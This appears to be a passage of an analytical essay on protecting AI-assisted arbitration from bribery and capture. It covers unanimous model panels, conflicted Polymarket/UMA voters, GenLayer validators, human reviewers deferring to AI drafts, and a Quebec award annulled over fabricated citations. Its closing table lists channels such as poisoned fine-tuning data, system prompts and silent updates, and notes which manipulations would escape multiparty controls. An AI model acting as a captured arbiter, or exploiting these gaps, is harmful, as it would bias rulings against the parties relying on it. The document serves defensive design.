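A panel is more useful if the operator accepts only unanimous rulings and sends the rest to a human arbitrator. A briber then has to capture all three models, which has a probability of $p^3$, or about 0.01%, if the risks are independent. Capturing one model would only send the case to the human. The shared 3% risk remains, and referrals can be expensive. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items, although three judges would agree more often.

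The record of dissent could also expose favouritism that outcome statistics miss. In the earlier audit example, a favoured company with 40 cases a year won eight more than it should have, and an auditor needed almost three years of cases to find it. Suppose instead that one captured model decides cases alongside two honest ones, and that a model ordinarily sides with a given company against both others in 2% of cases. The captured model would cast about nine lone votes for the favoured company in a year, compared with about one by chance. The auditor could identify the model and the beneficiary within the year.

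This works only if the operator checks each model and each party separately. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation sometimes fell while majority decisions became less reliable. An operator that watched only the average could mistake a partly captured panel for a more independent one.

### When the voters have bets

Polymarket has divided the power to decide among far more voters than any AI panel would have, but the results have been poor. When traders dispute an outcome twice, holders of UMA tokens vote on it, with one vote for each token. Voters on the losing side lose some of their staked tokens to voters on the winning side.

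In March 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with Donald Trump. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that the market resolved to "yes" although no agreement existed, after a single wallet had cast about 25% of the votes. About $7 million was at stake. Polymarket called the incident unprecedented but refused refunds. UMA later allowed only 37 approved addresses to propose outcomes, but this did not change who could vote.

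In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) found that nothing stops the voters who decide these disputes from ruling on their own bets. According to Yellow's account of the investigation, at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over the past year, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

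*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a separate analysis for Barron's, found interested voters in 36 of 50 randomly chosen disputes from a four-month period. That is much higher than one in five, and the difference may reflect the period or the way each newspaper linked voters to bets. In all 36, these voters voted for the outcome they had bet on. That alone doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely expects a "yes" would both bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said these votes had not changed any result.

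Penalizing voters who end up in the minority is supposed to keep them honest, but the penalty applies even when the minority is right. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026) disputes the assumption that voters will converge on the correct or fair answer. Devor describes a $12 million market on whether Trump had talked to China's president in March 2026. The odds of "yes" rose as high as 96.5%, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the vote announced support for it. Polymarket then stated that credible reporting did not support a "yes", and dozens of voters switched. They may have found the statement convincing or wanted to avoid the penalty.

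Votes are also cheap compared with what they decide. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the value of all UMA tokens at $95 million, when traders had exchanged $242 million in the market on Zelensky's suit. Trading volume exaggerates what anyone could win, since the same contract can change hands many times. The article's figures imply that about 22 million tokens took part in an average vote. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, an attacker could buy that many for about $11 million, though buying so many would push up the price. The attacker could sell the tokens afterwards. Large holders can win a vote without buying any more tokens.

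One voter, known as Scout, defended voting on his own bets by telling the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest" (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). People with money at stake probably study the rules more carefully. Courts deal with the same problem by letting interested parties present the evidence and having someone else decide.

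AI models could take over that second role. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, telling them to use only information from before the vote. The best three agreed with the final result 88–90% of the time, and the weakest 71%. But the study took UMA's ruling as the right answer, so a model that correctly rejected a manipulated result would have been marked wrong.

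GenLayer, a blockchain network for contracts that require judgment, uses AI models in place of human voters. Each validator runs a language model, and the network selects a small group of validators at random, so nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. One validator in the group proposes a result, the others decide whether to accept it, and anyone who objects can pay to appeal to a larger group. An attacker who controls 20% of all validators would have a majority in 5.8% of random groups of five, but in only 1.2% of groups of eleven.

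These calculations assume that the remaining validators judge independently. If most of them run the same cheap model, a party whose document fools that model wins both the first vote and the appeal. A network that paid validators for agreeing with the majority would also have UMA's problem, since validators would be safest using the same model as everyone else.

### The arbitrator who reviews the draft

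How much protection the AAA's human arbitrator provides depends on how often the arbitrator would reject a bad draft. The AAA has published no figures on this, and it had little data as of March 2026 because there had been no awards.

Evidence from medicine suggests that experts often defer to AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. An arbitrator has more time to think and can check written reasons. But well-written reasons can make a wrong result more convincing, and a provider that promises lower costs needs arbitrators to work quickly. In close cases, a biased draft may look as reasonable as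 an unbiased one.

A low rate of changes could mean either good drafts or careless reviewers. To find out which, the provider could occasionally insert a draft with a known error, and correct the error before the award if the arbitrator missed it. The arbitrator could also record a provisional result before seeing the draft. That would show when the arbitrator defers to the model, and give the model less influence over the arbitrator's first impression.

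Because the arbitrator can overrule the model, a party can still bribe the arbitrator. Requiring reasons for every departure from the model's draft would make bribery riskier, but it would also encourage honest arbitrators to approve drafts they doubted. A better rule would require an explanation whenever the award differs from the arbitrator's own provisional result.

### The Canadian award

In April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court considered what happens when an arbitrator relies too heavily on AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a care home operator and its association had claimed about CAD 1.2 million from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice.

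Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the writings and cases the arbitrator cited for his own legal analysis did not exist or were irrelevant. His only other citations came from the parties. The court concluded that he had probably handed part of the decision to an AI system. It annulled the award because the parties had chosen him to decide, and the parties could then appoint someone else. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of its kind.

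The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it said that a false citation won't always justify annulment. It also refused to reconsider whether the 90-day deadline was lawful, because an application to annul an award is not an appeal. A captured arbiter could therefore produce a biased award that survives in court, as long as it cites real cases. In this case, the losing side could prove that the citations were fake. Otherwise it would have needed other evidence, such as a sealed copy of the draft.

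The decision helps parties who agreed to an AI arbiter even less. A guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, quoted by Arbitration Matters, advises arbitrators not to delegate legal analysis that could influence the outcome. The AAA's model writes that kind of analysis, but with both parties' consent. Arbitration Matters expects parties who consented to have very little room to challenge an award on the ground that AI helped decide it.

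Providers can fill this gap by offering their own appeal. A different human arbitrator would decide from the filings, without seeing the AI draft or the first award. Insurers can afford more appeals than homeowners, so the provider should charge consumers little or nothing. An appeal also depends on the loser suspecting a mistake, which is unlikely when the award looks reasonable. Sending a random selection of cases to a second arbitrator would cover people who don't appeal, although ordinary disagreement between arbitrators would hide a 1% tilt.

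### Multiparty control for each channel

Dividing control works best when the people or models involved have different employers, suppliers and information.

| Channel | Protection from multiparty control | Most useful division | What would probably escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: fine-tuning | Moderate | Separate teams tune the panel's models on separate examples; keyholders approve the weights | Bad examples from a supplier that all the teams use |
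| Training data: pretraining | Weak | Models whose developers use substantially different text | A preference that several models learned from the same web pages |
| System prompt | Strong | Both sides' keyholders approve the exact wording after independent tests | Wording whose effect nobody noticed |
| Sources read | Weak for filings; moderate for outside sources | Separate sources, and a human arbitrator when the models disagree | An exhibit that misleads every model |
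| Updates | Strong for open models; weak for closed ones | Keyholders approve each new version | A change the developer makes without changing the version name |
| The developer's interests | Moderate | Models from unrelated developers, and keyholders the owner can't appoint or dismiss | An interest the developers share, or government pressure on all of them |
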